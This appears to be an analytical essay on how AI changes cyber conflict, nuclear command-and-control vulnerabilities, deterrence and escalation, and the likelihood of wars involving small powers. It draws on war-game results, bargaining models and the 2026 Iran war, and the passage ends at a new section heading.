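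Governments threaten harsher retaliation for serious cyberattacks. In *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, Gartzke and Lindsay (2016) note that the United States has kept every option open, including a nuclear one, for a deliberate attack that cripples its vital infrastructure. They think this sets a rough upper limit on what attackers will do, but that nobody believes such threats for everyday intrusions. The U.S. Army's *The Role of Cyber Conflict in Nuclear Deterrence* connects this to the stability–instability paradox, since the fear of nuclear war leaves room for low-level cyberattacks. RUSI's *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World* considers how Britain could deter a repeat of an attack that had disrupted essential services and endangered lives. It argues that cyber measures have to be part of a wider strategy that draws on other kinds of power.

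Cyber weapons also make poor threats, because a threat detailed enough to be believed lets the victim fix the flaw the weapon relies on. Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iranian uranium enrichment, took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but engineers patched the flaws it used within weeks of its discovery.

Anonymity protects an attacker that wants a concession much less than it protects spies and thieves, because the attacker has to reveal what it wants, which narrows the list of suspects.

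### How AI changes the costs

AI can change c, r and p. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a successful attack is worth 10 to the attacker, that preparing it costs 1, and that there is a 10 per cent chance of a punishment that would mean a loss of 10. The attack is worth trying if its chance of success is above 20 per cent. If AI cuts the preparation cost to 0.2 and halves the chance of punishment, the threshold falls to 7 per cent, so the attacker will try many targets it would previously have left alone. But if defenders use AI to cut the chance of success from 30 per cent to 5 per cent, the attack is not worth trying even at the lower threshold.

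Cyberattacks do seem to be getting easier to carry out. In May 2026 Google reported that AI tools were making sophisticated attacks easier to develop, while also helping defensive research. *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026) describes cases in which people misused Anthropic's Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026. One was a Russian-aligned spying campaign against more than 20 government and defence organisations in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. In another, a single activist targeted European political parties. According to Anthropic, campaigns like these would have needed many skilled people a year earlier.

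This also makes attribution harder. Investigators used to treat sophistication as a sign that a state was behind an attack, but Anthropic no longer considers it reliable. A government could therefore blame a rival state for a criminal gang's attack, or a state could more easily pass off its own attack as a gang's.

However, Anthropic chose its most notable cases, so they don't show how common such campaigns are. Using AI can also create new evidence about attackers. Anthropic could observe how these attackers used its models, but attackers who run AI on their own computers would leave no such record.

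### More known flaws, but not necessarily more attacks by states

The number of software flaws that researchers publicly report has risen rapidly, passing 100,000 for 2026 by 18 November (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*). The number that attackers are known to have used has grown more slowly.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws disclosed per month | 5,045 (January 2026) | 10,740 (August 2026) |
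| Flaws that attackers used, by Google's count | 127 (all of 2025) | 141 (January to August 2026) |
| Flaws that attackers used before a fix was available | 78 (2024) | 90 (2025) |

The figures for 2026 come from *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026). At that pace, attackers would use about 210 flaws in 2026, two-thirds more than in 2025. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Google puts the growth at almost 100 per cent, presumably from a different comparison. Google attributes the rise mostly to attackers making faster use of flaws that are already public, rather than to a large increase in secret ones.

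Findings from the security firm VulnCheck are more reassuring. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the firm found attackers had used 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI, or 1.3 per cent, about the same as the rate for all flaws. The number of flaws that attackers used within a month of publication held steady at roughly 200 in the first half of 2026. But the median delay between a flaw's publication and its use fell from 120 days to 80. VulnCheck's researcher thinks that, for now, the most advanced AI models are more likely to help defenders.

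Defenders benefit only if someone fixes the flaws, and these figures don't show how often that happens. Poireault also reports that Anthropic had announced more than 23,000 findings through Project Glasswing, its programme that uses AI to find flaws. By July, 126 of them, about 0.5 per cent, had led to entries in the public catalogue of software flaws, and VulnCheck could confirm attacks using only one.

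None of these figures counts attacks by states. A single flaw might let a spy agency attack one ministry or let criminals attack thousands of companies. The closest figure is in The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026), which reports that Google attributed 42 of the 90 flaws that attackers exploited in 2025 before a fix was available. State-sponsored spying groups had definitely or probably used 15 of the 42, and companies that sell surveillance tools had used 18. More than half of the 90 were unattributed, so the rise from 78 the year before could easily have nothing to do with states.

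Other reports have similar limits. Palmer (2026), in *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike*, reports a security company's finding that AI-enabled attacks nearly doubled in a year. But that figure isn't limited to attacks by states, and it would rise if existing attackers started using AI without attacking more often. Collins (2026), in *UK faces the most state-sponsored cyberattacks in Europe*, cites a Microsoft warning and calls the number of state-sponsored attacks on Britain unprecedented. This is more direct evidence that states are attacking more often, but it doesn't show how much of the increase is due to AI.

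### Do cyber operations replace armed force?

A government that can sabotage a factory with a cyberattack may not need to bomb it. If AI makes such attacks cheaper and more effective, governments might use them more often instead of going to war.

There is good evidence that cyber operations rarely make crises more violent. Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, reviews statistical studies, war games, survey experiments and research on conventional wars, and finds no link between cyber operations and more violent crises. In some cases the operations seem to have had a calming effect. This may be partly because they do limited physical damage, arouse weaker emotions than more visible attacks, and give leaders a way to act without using force.

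This doesn't show that cyber operations replace wars, because most of them happen in disputes that would have stayed peaceful anyway. Gartzke and Lindsay argue that cyber operations usually complement other forms of power, for example when hackers disable a radar before an air strike. The 2015 cyberattack on Ukraine's electricity supply came during an armed conflict that Russia later expanded into a full invasion.

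Whether cyber operations make war more or less likely depends on how many replace the use of force and how many provoke it. Suppose a government carries out 30 cyber operations in a decade. Two of them replace armed attacks, and each of the 30 has a 2 per cent chance of provoking an armed conflict. On average, the operations prevent two conflicts and cause 0.6. If AI raises the number of operations to 120 but the extra ones replace no attacks, they still prevent two conflicts but cause 2.4. AI could therefore make war more likely by increasing the number of cyberattacks, even if each one remained unlikely to escalate.

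### A weapon that works only if it stays secret

The evidence that cyberattacks rarely escalate comes from operations that did not involve nuclear forces. Gartzke and Lindsay broadly agree with sceptics that people exaggerate the threat of cyberwar, but make an exception for attacks on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

They argue that nuclear deterrence depends on openness as well as destructive power. Most weapons become less effective if the enemy learns about them, but a country gains little protection from knowing about its rival's nuclear missiles, because a single one that gets through can destroy a city. The Soviet Union could therefore parade its missiles through Red Square and let American satellites photograph its bases. This helped both sides form similar estimates of how destructive a war would be.

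A cyber weapon against NC3 has to stay secret, because a state that reveals it has disabled its rival's launch orders gives the rival a chance to repair the system. Gartzke and Lindsay call this the cyber commitment problem, because the rival can't credibly promise to leave the flaw alone. The weapon may help a state win a war, but it can't deter one, and it means the state knows something about who would win that its rival doesn't.

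The bargaining model shows why this is dangerous. Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1. Both think A has a 50 per cent chance of winning a war. Whoever wins, each side would suffer losses of 0.3, which includes the risk of nuclear retaliation. Any settlement that gives A between 0.2 and 0.8 is better for both than fighting.

Now suppose A secretly breaks into B's NC3. A believes this has raised its chance of winning to 90 per cent and cut its expected losses from fighting to 0.05, so it expects 0.85 from war. B doesn't know about the intrusion and still won't concede more than 0.8. If A reveals the intrusion, B will repair its system and A will lose its advantage. A therefore does better by attacking, even though B would concede nearly everything if it knew how weak it was.

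If A is wrong and B can still retaliate, the war is worth only 0.2 to A, far less than B would have conceded.

Gartzke and Lindsay set out what might happen in a nuclear crisis, depending on what the victim has detected:

| What the victim believes | Nobody has compromised its NC3 | A rival has compromised its NC3 |
|---|---|---|
| There is no intruder | Deterrence holds | War is more likely, because the victim overrates its position |
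| There is an intruder it can't remove | The rival can bluff, or the victim may strike early | The rival can extract concessions, or the victim may strike early |
| It has removed an intruder | Hostility grows | Hostility grows |

Other analysts had concentrated on the middle row, where a government that doubts it could retaliate later may feel it must use its weapons or lose them. Gartzke and Lindsay accept this danger but note that such a government might also compromise after learning how weak it is. They worry more about an undetected intrusion, because the victim will then stand firm when it should back down. They think this is most likely when a strong cyber power confronts a much weaker one, as when the United States confronts North Korea.

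They think nuclear crises are rare and that cyberattacks add slightly to a very small risk of nuclear war. Lindsay (2019) emphasises in a later essay that it is also extremely hard to get into NC3 and keep secret control of it. AI that helps a lone activist break into a political party's computers may be of little use against an isolated military network.

There is some evidence that states would try. An East German intelligence officer obtained documents that allegedly described Canopy Wing, an American Cold War programme for blocking Soviet military communications just before an attack. Gartzke and Lindsay point out that such a plan would make little sense unless the United States also struck Soviet nuclear forces, because the Soviet Union would eventually have restored communications and expected another attack.

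### When spying looks like preparation for an attack

States have good reasons to spy on each other's NC3 in peacetime, and an intruder only gathering information can look much like one preparing sabotage. Discovering an intruder is more alarming when the victim already fears a strike. Suppose a rival planning a nuclear strike would certainly break in first, while one not planning a strike has a 20 per cent chance of breaking in to spy. If the victim previously thought there was a 1 per cent chance of a strike, the discovery should raise its estimate to about 5 per cent. In a crisis, if its estimate was already 20 per cent, it should rise to about 56 per cent.

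Easier spying would make each discovered intrusion less alarming, but it would also make harmless intrusions more common. If AI gave a rival with no plan to attack an 80 per cent chance of breaking in, finding an intruder in the same crisis would raise the estimated chance of a planned attack to only 24 per cent, but harmless intrusions would be four times as common. Officers would also have to know how routine such spying had become. The intruder might not be acting on a government's orders. In September 2026, The Record reported Google's statement that its Gemini model had breached three companies during a security test.

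Shared equipment could also lead to inadvertent escalation. Many sensors and data centres now serve both conventional and nuclear forces. A state might attack one to gain an advantage in a conventional war, without realising that its enemy also relied on it for nuclear warning. The enemy could see this as the start of a nuclear attack.

In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, Schneider argues that the danger depends on how a state builds its networks. A separate nuclear network with a few large hubs is the most tempting target for a deliberate first strike, because the attacker can be confident of what it will disable. If conventional forces use the same hubs, inadvertent escalation is the greatest danger. A dispersed network shared by nuclear and conventional forces is harder to disable, but its complexity makes accidents more likely. A dispersed, separate network is the safest against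 cyberattack, but also the least efficient and most expensive.

She considers attacks that corrupt data more dangerous than those that shut equipment down. Officers might believe the false data, or find one error and stop trusting accurate data too.

### What players did with a way into the enemy's NC3

The best experimental evidence comes from a war game that Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer describe in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023). They ran it with 580 players in 115 teams, mostly of four to six people, at American universities and military institutions, in several other countries and online. About 15 per cent of the players described themselves as cyber experts, and a similar share as nuclear experts.

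Each team played the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour over a border region. In a milder scenario, the neighbour stirred up an uprising and claimed the region. In a more severe one, it invaded, mobilised its nuclear forces and was considering using them first. The teams wrote a plan for each scenario, choosing from 16 types of action. Nobody played the neighbour, so every team faced the same situation.

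Schneider and colleagues randomly gave each team one of four combinations of two cards. Teams learned from one card whether they had an exploit, meaning a way to attack the neighbour's NC3, and from the other whether the neighbour had an exploit against theirs. Each exploit was highly likely to succeed and would stop the victim from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time.

| What the team had | Used the exploit, uprising | Used the exploit, invasion | Put nuclear forces on alert, uprising | Chose nuclear attack, invasion |
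|---|---|---|---|---|
| An exploit only | 45% | 82% | 41% | 21% |
| An exploit and a vulnerability | About half as many | 92% | 38% | 11% |
| A vulnerability only | – | – | 28% | 0 |
| Neither | – | – | 28% | 0 |

No team chose a nuclear attack in the uprising scenario. In the invasion scenario 9 per cent of teams did, and all of them had an exploit. If the four groups were about equal in size, the 21 per cent in one group is about six teams and the 11 per cent in another is about three, so the difference between those two groups could easily be chance. The contrast between teams with and without an exploit is stronger, because if the exploit made no difference, the chance that all nine teams that chose a nuclear attack would have had one is less than 1 in 500.

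In the invasion scenario, vulnerable teams without an exploit were the least likely to put their forces on alert. Many players said the vulnerability had made them more cautious about nuclear weapons, and some doubted that their own weapons would work. Many analysts had instead expected vulnerable states to strike first out of fear.

Players who had an exploit were much more confident, although both cards described the weapon in nearly the same uncertain terms. Their most common reason for using it was to limit the neighbour's ability to launch a nuclear attack. Many also thought it less escalatory than other options because it was covert. In the invasion scenario, just over 30 per cent of the teams without an exploit included one in their plans anyway.

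The plans give mixed evidence on whether cyberattacks replace armed force. In the invasion scenario, 43 teams described a counterforce campaign. Twenty planned to use only a cyberattack on NC3, and nineteen planned to combine one with other attacks, such as air strikes. The remaining four planned other attacks but no cyberattack on NC3. The option of a cyberattack may have kept some teams from bombing nuclear sites, but it seems to have made bombing look safer to others.

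Vulnerability was indirectly dangerous because it led some teams to automate or delegate nuclear launch. One team told its junior commanders to respond to a successful attack on NC3 with nuclear weapons, even if no nuclear attack had occurred. A cyberattack or a computer fault could then have started a nuclear war.

Schneider and colleagues deliberately tested an exploit far more effective than any real one is likely to be, so the percentages don't predict what governments would do. Only one side was playing, so the game also can't fully test Gartzke and Lindsay's argument, which depends on two sides having different beliefs. But it does support their claim that leaders would find such a weapon very hard to resist.

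### Could AI make NC3 safer?

States could use AI to find and fix flaws in their own NC3 before an enemy finds them. Defenders have an advantage because they can examine their own software and equipment in full, while an attacker has to discover how they work from outside. *Examining pathways through which narrow AI systems might increase the likelihood of nuclear war*, a set of Rethink Priorities research notes last edited in 2023, points out that this would lower the risk if it made nuclear weapons more secure, or even if it only made them seem so. Conversely, leaders who wrongly believe their weapons are vulnerable may still strike first.

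The defence doesn't have to be perfect. In the example with A and B, A expects 0.85 from war if its intrusion works and 0.2 if it fails. B would concede 0.8, so A prefers war only if it is more than 92 per cent sure that the intrusion will work. If regular AI-assisted checks cut that confidence to 60 per cent, war is worth only 0.59 to A, so a settlement is possible again. But the war games suggest that leaders may stay confident when they should have doubts.

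A state also has to create those doubts without revealing how its defences work, which is easier if it shows that it has backups. British submarine captains, for example, carry written orders for what to do after a nuclear attack, so an attacker can't prevent retaliation just by disabling computers in London. Schneider and colleagues recommend networks with fewer central hubs and more routes for sending orders. Burdette and his RAND colleagues urge the US military to use AI in ways that improve cyber resilience.

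AI can make warning networks more resilient when some sensors fail, by piecing together a picture from the rest. But this usually means sending all the data to a few large processing centres, which then become better targets. If officers don't understand how the software reaches its conclusions, a small amount of false data could destroy their trust in all of it. AI that looks for intruders will also raise false alarms, which an enemy could deliberately trigger to make a government doubt its own weapons.

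Finding flaws faster than engineers can fix them could make a crisis worse. NC3 is hard to update quickly, because a faulty change could block a genuine order or cause a false alarm. A government that learned of a serious flaw and couldn't repair it in time might delegate or automate its launch decisions, as some of the vulnerable teams did. AI-aided defence is therefore most useful in peacetime, when engineers have time to test a repair and a newly found intruder is most likely to be a spy.

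## Does AI make wars involving small powers more likely?

AI probably makes a strong state more likely to attack a weak one from the air, because it puts fewer of the attacker's own people at risk. Cheap drones like those used in Ukraine can make invasions less likely. In a dispute between two weak states, the effect depends largely on which one gets the weapons first. Limited wars between nuclear-armed rivals such as India and Pakistan are harder to predict. AI in nuclear command could encourage them by making retaliation more certain, and it could also encourage the weaker side by making escalation harder to control.

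### What AI did in the war on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces found many of their targets with the Maven Smart System, software made by Palantir. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. It then identified targets, picked the unit best placed to hit each one, and proposed a line of attack and a weapon. A commander could approve all this on a single screen. After a strike, the software could review the damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes.

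American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* adds that AI cut the time needed to get intelligence about threats to aircrews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. The head of Air Force Special Operations Command said this made the crews safer.

AI therefore reduced what the attacker would lose by fighting. In the bargaining model, this leads the attacker to demand more and run a greater risk of war. A weak state that expects this can concede more, but it may not know how much more the stronger state now wants.

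This doesn't mean AI caused the war. The United States had far more air power than Iran with or without Maven, and both it and Israel had already attacked Iran in June 2025. The war is better evidence of which burdens of war AI can and can't reduce.

### The costs Iran could still impose

Iran responded with attacks on American bases and on shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, a main route for Gulf oil. John (2026), in *The Iran war has cost U.S. households nearly $2,000 each*, reports that Pentagon data put American war costs above $47 billion by November. Moody's estimates the cost per household at nearly $2,000, which implies a total of around $250 billion across roughly 130 million households, about five times the Pentagon's figure. Better targeting does little to reduce household costs like these.

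President Trump announced on 15 June that he had signed a document formally ending the war, just over 15 weeks after it began, according to The Straits Times' *The costs of the Iran war* (2026). But by July there were new attacks on ships, and CBS News' *Iran War Updates* put oil back near $95 a barrel. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that in late November Iran was still attacking American forces and the few tankers that risked the strait. Trump and his vice president acknowledged that the war had probably contributed to their party's losses in the November elections.

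This looks like the frequent, indecisive fighting that Gartzke expects when machines make war less of a burden for one side. But Iran's position beside the strait, rather than AI, explains much of it.

Speed also brought diminishing returns. According to O'Connor, the admiral running the campaign reportedly told the White House in July that his forces had mostly run out of designated targets. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

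On the first day of the war, an American cruise missile hit a girls' primary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor gives the toll as 156 civilians, 120 of them children, and Klare puts it at more than 170. According to GZERO Media's *How AI is being used in the Iran war*, American forces thought they were attacking a nearby Revolutionary Guard naval base. The school had once been part of a military base, and the intelligence maps were out of date.

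Accounts of AI's role in the Minab strike differ. Officials told the *New York Times* in March that the cause was probably human error rather than new technology. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a later Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site. Both accounts could be true, because software working from an old map will suggest the wrong building, and an officer with little time may approve it. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

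Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI could speed up these errors. In a war against a nuclear-armed state, a building shown incorrectly on an old map could contain nuclear weapons.

### How cheap drones raise the price of an invasion

Ukraine has used similar technology to make attacking it more expensive. Vision of Humanity, a website of the Institute for Economics and Peace, reports that Ukraine's production capacity reached nearly five million drones in 2025. The number of drone strikes recorded worldwide rose from 364 in 2018 to more than 42,000 in 2025. About four in five of the strikes recorded since 2018 were in the war between Russia and Ukraine.

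Ukrainian officials say they have only partly introduced autonomy, but it already helps against jamming. The Saker Scout drone can recognise 64 categories of Russian military equipment and complete an attack after losing its GPS or radio signal. Ukraine has also captured an enemy position using only unmanned systems.

In the worked example, the chance of war was 12.5 per cent when war would cost the state making demands 0.2 of the prize's value. If drones raise that cost to 0.3 and nothing else changes, the chance falls to zero, because the state prefers a smaller demand that its rival is sure to accept. Drones may also reduce the state's odds of winning, but in this model that alone doesn't change the risk of war if both sides know the new odds, because the state lowers its demand by the same amount.

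A defender's drones can prevent a war only if the attacker considers them before attacking. Russia invaded in 2022, before Ukraine had built most of its drone industry, so the war is better evidence of how drones affect an invasion than of whether they deter one. A future attacker that has watched Ukraine should expect higher losses. However, many small states could not produce drones on Ukraine's scale. Attackers can also use drones, and Russia's V2U can find targets without a link to an operator.

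A strong state that wants territory has more reason to hold back, while one that wants to punish a weak rival or destroy its weapons from a distance has less reason to.

### When both states are weak

Two weak states can often buy the same drones, so AI may lower both sides' costs of fighting. In the worked example, halving both sides' costs left the chance of war unchanged, but lowering every cost by 0.05 doubled it. If neither state has nuclear weapons, they also have no nuclear risk of their own to deter them from fighting.

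The timing may matter more than the average cost. Suppose A already has attack drones, which give it a 70 per cent chance of winning, and B will receive its own next year, which will cut A's chance to 50 per cent. Let a and b be the two sides' costs of war. Fighting now is worth 0.7 − a to A. The most it can get by negotiating next year is 0.5 + b. Leaving aside whatever A would gain in the meantime, it does better to attack now if

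a + b < 0.2.

This is a commitment problem, because B can't credibly promise not to use its new strength. Cheap weapons make the problem worse because they can change the balance of power quickly and they lower the costs on the left of the inequality.

Weak states may also get AI help from a stronger ally. The Washington Institute cites a report that the US military used a tool similar to Maven to help Saudi Arabia develop targets against the Houthis in Yemen. An ally can try to prevent a war by withholding such help, or make one easier to fight by providing it. Direct evidence about how AI affects wars between weak states is scarce, so most of these arguments are theoretical.

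### The stability–instability paradox

In a 1965 essay, the political scientist Glenn Snyder argued that nuclear weapons could make states more willing to fight smaller wars, even though the risk of catastrophe should make nuclear-armed rivals less willing to fight at all. If each side can retaliate after any attack, neither will start an all-out nuclear war, and both know it. A smaller war then looks safer, because the other side has good reason not to let it grow. This is the stability–instability paradox. The British strategist B. H. Liddell Hart made a similar point about the hydrogen bomb in 1954.

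Snyder applied the argument to limited nuclear strikes as well as conventional fighting. Each side might be less inhibited about using a few nuclear weapons if it believed that neither could win an all-out nuclear war.

Robert Jervis, writing in the 1980s, accepted the logic but doubted that it would work so neatly in practice. A state that starts a small war can't be sure of keeping it small, because leaders misread each other and each side may think it is showing more restraint than the other. *Revisiting the 'stability–instability paradox' in AI-enabled warfare* (Johnson, 2024) explains that this doubt leads to two versions of the paradox. In the red-line model, a stable nuclear balance reliably limits escalation, so states can fight below that limit with little danger. In the brinkmanship model, every fight carries some risk of getting out of control, and states use that risk to frighten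 each other into concessions.

The two models differ on q, the chance that a war turns nuclear. In the red-line model, q is close to zero for small wars, while in the brinkmanship model it is never close to zero. Both models predict more small wars, but only the brinkmanship model predicts that some of them could end in nuclear use.

### Johnson's argument about AI

Johnson accepts that AI could improve early warning and help leaders understand a crisis, which would make a successful first strike harder. But he doubts that this would make small wars safer. He uses Jervis's analogy of a game of chicken, which better brakes don't make safer because the drivers go faster to be as frightening as before. In the same way, governments with better warning systems may take more provocative steps until the danger returns to its earlier level.

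In the earlier table of nuclear risk, halving q from 1 per cent left the chance of nuclear war unchanged because the number of wars doubled, but other changes in q raised or lowered it. Extra risk-taking could therefore cancel out the benefit, as the analogy suggests, but whether it does depends on how much q and the number of wars change.

Johnson also argues that AI-enabled weapons reduce human control by making war faster and more complicated. He illustrates this with two fictional accounts of a crisis over Taiwan in 2030. In one, each side's AI adviser interprets the other's precautions as preparations for an attack. At 7.20 in the morning, the American system recommends a show of force. By 7.50 Chinese leaders have authorised a conventional strike on American forces, and five minutes later the American system recommends a limited nuclear response.

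In the other scenario, Chinese drones that have lost contact with their controllers attack an American aircraft carrier. The United States bombs a Chinese nuclear submarine base, and China explodes a nuclear weapon high above the sea near Hawaii.

These stories help identify how a small fight could grow, but they aren't evidence that it would. Johnson presents them as a way to challenge assumptions, not as forecasts. The leaders in the first story accept nearly everything their software recommends, but he notes that they might instead have bought time to think and avoided war.

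### Did nuclear weapons encourage the fighting in Kashmir?

India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. The next year, Pakistan secretly placed a large force in mountain outposts near Kargil, on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir. *Conditional restraint* describes how India responded with reinforcements and air strikes, and its soldiers climbed cliffs to retake the positions. More than 1,000 people died, but India did not cross the dividing line.

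The Kargil war looks like a textbook case of the paradox, in which nuclear weapons emboldened Pakistan to send its troops and kept India from expanding the war. These are separate claims, and both are disputed. Gerchicoff (2013), in *Restraining Kargil*, argues that nuclear deterrence best explains why there was no full-scale war, while *Conditional restraint* rejects that explanation. War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Weapons Did Not Embolden Pakistan* disputes the claim about Pakistan.

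Bailo and Goldsmith (2021), in *No paradox here?*, show how hard it is to tell from officials' statements why India stayed on its side of the line. India's army chief during the war said the main reason was that India wanted international support. The scholar Paul Kapur accepts this. Another scholar, Sumit Ganguly, argues that world opinion could not have restrained a government facing an election and an angry public, and infers that Pakistan's nuclear weapons did. Bailo and Goldsmith think the available evidence is not enough to show which scholar is right.

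Cohen, a political scientist who thinks the paradox does explain conflict in South Asia, suggests it may fade as leaders gain experience. Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, may have adopted a more moderate foreign policy after a ten-month military crisis with India in 2002. If so, a frightening crisis can teach leaders that limited war is less safe than they had thought.

In May 2025 India attacked targets in Pakistan after gunmen killed tourists at Pahalgam, in Indian-controlled Kashmir. The fighting lasted four days. India, the stronger side, was more willing to attack Pakistani territory than in 1999, but the war stayed conventional. This fits the red-line model better than the idea that nuclear weapons simply hold India back.

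An Indian officer said that an AI targeting system used in the fighting had been 94 per cent accurate, according to Nazir and Imtiaz (2026) in *The Algorithm and the Bomb*. They point out that this would make about one strike in 17 potentially wrong, and that a mistaken strike on a missile unit with both conventional and nuclear roles could have severe consequences. The figure is hard to interpret, because an error could mean anything from missing a truck to hitting the wrong base.

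Nazir and Imtiaz also describe AI-generated audio, spread on social media, in which a Pakistani commander appeared to declare a nuclear alert. They argue such fakes could have led to a nuclear confrontation. They don't report that either government acted on the recording, but if leaders have only minutes to decide, a fake could influence them before it is exposed.

No war between nuclear-armed states has yet led to nuclear use, but there have been too few such wars to show that the risk is small. War on the Rocks lists two occasions on which the forces of two nuclear-armed states had fought each other, the Sino-Soviet border conflict of 1969 and Kargil. Adding the Indian and Pakistani air strikes of 2019 and the fighting of 2025 makes four. Even if these cases were independent and equally dangerous, they would only rule out a q (the chance that one such war leads to nuclear use) above 53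 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. The record is consistent with a q of 1 per cent or of 30 per cent.

### What the statistics show

To avoid relying on a few famous crises, researchers have compared large numbers of pairs of states. Two of the best-known studies reached different conclusions. Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, found support for the paradox. Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, used what they considered more suitable methods and did not find support for it.

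| Type of pair | Rauchhaus | Bell and Miller |
|---|---|---|
| Both have nuclear weapons: war | Much less likely | No significant difference |
| Both have nuclear weapons: smaller conflicts | More risk-taking | No significant difference |
| Only one has nuclear weapons | More disputes and more war | More low-level conflict, but not more war |

Bell and Miller note that earlier work implied two nuclear-armed states were 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war. Too few such pairs have existed for any dataset to support an estimate that extreme.

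They also offer an explanation for the last row. States with nuclear weapons seem to get into more low-level conflicts because they expand their interests, rather than because the weapons protect them while they attack stronger rivals. If AI lets a state strike cheaply at long range, that state might expand its interests in the same way.

Bailo and Goldsmith object that both studies make the wrong comparison. Their own data cover 13,813 pairs in which neither state had nuclear weapons, and most of those pairs had no reason to fight. Both states had nuclear weapons in only 44 pairs, 25 of which had no recorded conflict. We can learn little about India and Pakistan from Britain and France, although both pairs have nuclear weapons.

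To get a better comparison, Bailo and Goldsmith built an artificial counterpart for each of three rivalries. They averaged the conflict levels of other pairs of states, weighting the pairs to match the rivalry's level of conflict before both sides had nuclear weapons. They then used the same weights to estimate how much conflict there would have been if the second state had not acquired nuclear weapons.

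India and Pakistan had more conflict than this estimate after 1990, when the study counts Pakistan as having become a nuclear power. China and India had less conflict than the estimate after 1988. The United States and North Korea did not have substantially more conflict than the estimate after 2006, though the data covered few years. Only one of the three rivalries therefore fits the general paradox. In E-International Relations' *Ignore the Paradox*, Bailo and Goldsmith call the evidence for the paradox "very flimsy".

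*Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb* (2026) argues that studies have had mixed results because researchers overlooked indirect conflicts. A government that fears nuclear escalation might support a proxy instead of sending its own army, and a study that counts only direct fighting between nuclear states would miss that war. Until researchers settle this question, the paradox is best treated as a pattern in some rivalries, probably including the one between India and Pakistan, rather than a general law.

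### What AI in nuclear command would add

AI could make nuclear retaliation more certain by helping a state detect attacks, protect its communications or send orders. If the stability-instability paradox holds, this would also make small wars more likely. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager, 2024) uses a formal model in which each side's temptation to strike first depends on the other's ability to retaliate. In that model, conventional war becomes much less likely when one side has reason to strike first, presumably because leaders avoid any fight that could trigger a nuclear attack. AI that removed this danger would therefore remove one reason to avoid small wars.

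If AI made escalation harder to control, and leaders knew it, limited war should look more dangerous and fewer of them should risk it.

But even a danger that everyone can see may not restrain both sides equally. Bailo and Goldsmith interpret their results using Powell's 2015 model of brinkmanship, which covers disputes where a weaker state cares more about the issue than its stronger opponent. In the model, using more conventional force improves a state's chance of winning if the war stays limited, but also raises the risk of nuclear war. The stronger state may therefore hold back its best forces, which can encourage the weaker state to start a small conflict it would otherwise lose.

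To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose Pakistan would gain 10 from a successful raid, India would gain 20 from answering it with a major attack, and each would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war.

- If a major attack carries a 1 per cent risk of nuclear war, India's expected nuclear loss is 10. It would attack, so Pakistan has nothing to gain from the raid and stays at home.
- If AI raises that risk to 3 per cent, India's expected loss is 30, and it no longer attacks. If a raid without a major response carries a risk of only 0.5 per cent, Pakistan's expected loss is 5, so the raid is worthwhile.

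In this example, making escalation harder to control causes a small conflict and raises the chance of nuclear war from zero to 0.5 per cent. India might still respond with limited force, as it did at Kargil, and that risk would make the raid less attractive. But the example shows why a more dangerous nuclear balance may not make everyone more cautious.

### Why small nuclear powers may want automation

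Small nuclear powers have more reason than large ones to worry about losing their weapons or their leaders in a surprise attack. Bailo and Goldsmith put Pakistan's overall capabilities at less than 20 per cent of India's, and North Korea's at less than 5 per cent of America's. American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader within a day of the war's start. Leaders who fear the same fate may want retaliation that doesn't depend on their survival. North Korea's 2022 law on its nuclear forces already provides for an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers their command system, though "automatic" could mean that officers would launch it under standing orders rather than that a machine would.

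Automating the launch order would help only if some weapons survived to receive it. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that some of a small arsenal survives a first strike, and a 50 per cent chance that someone then gives and transmits the order. The chance of retaliation is 10 per cent. Automation that raised the chance of a launch order to 95 per cent would raise the chance of retaliation to only 19 per cent. Moving or hiding the missiles so that the chance of some surviving rose to 80 per cent would raise it to 40 per cent without automation.

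Small states are also likely to have fewer warning satellites and radars, so their software would have less independent data to check an alarm against. A ruler who fears a coup has good reason not to give launch authority to a system that someone else could seize or alter.

Nazir and Imtiaz report that Pakistan has warned the UN General Assembly that using AI in nuclear weapon systems could lead to miscalculation and accidents. An official of Pakistan's Strategic Plans Division, which manages the country's nuclear arsenal, has said that new technology speeds up escalation by entangling conventional and nuclear weapons. Much less is known about North Korea's command system, so an opponent would struggle to tell whether any of it was automated.

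Nazir and Imtiaz favour "default-to-delay" software, which would slow the process down whenever it received unusual data. A state can accept delay most easily if it expects its weapons to survive an attack. Pakistan and North Korea would probably need more survivable forces before they agreed to it. If the paradox applies to them, those forces could make them more willing to fight small wars.

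## Does AI make war between great powers more likely?

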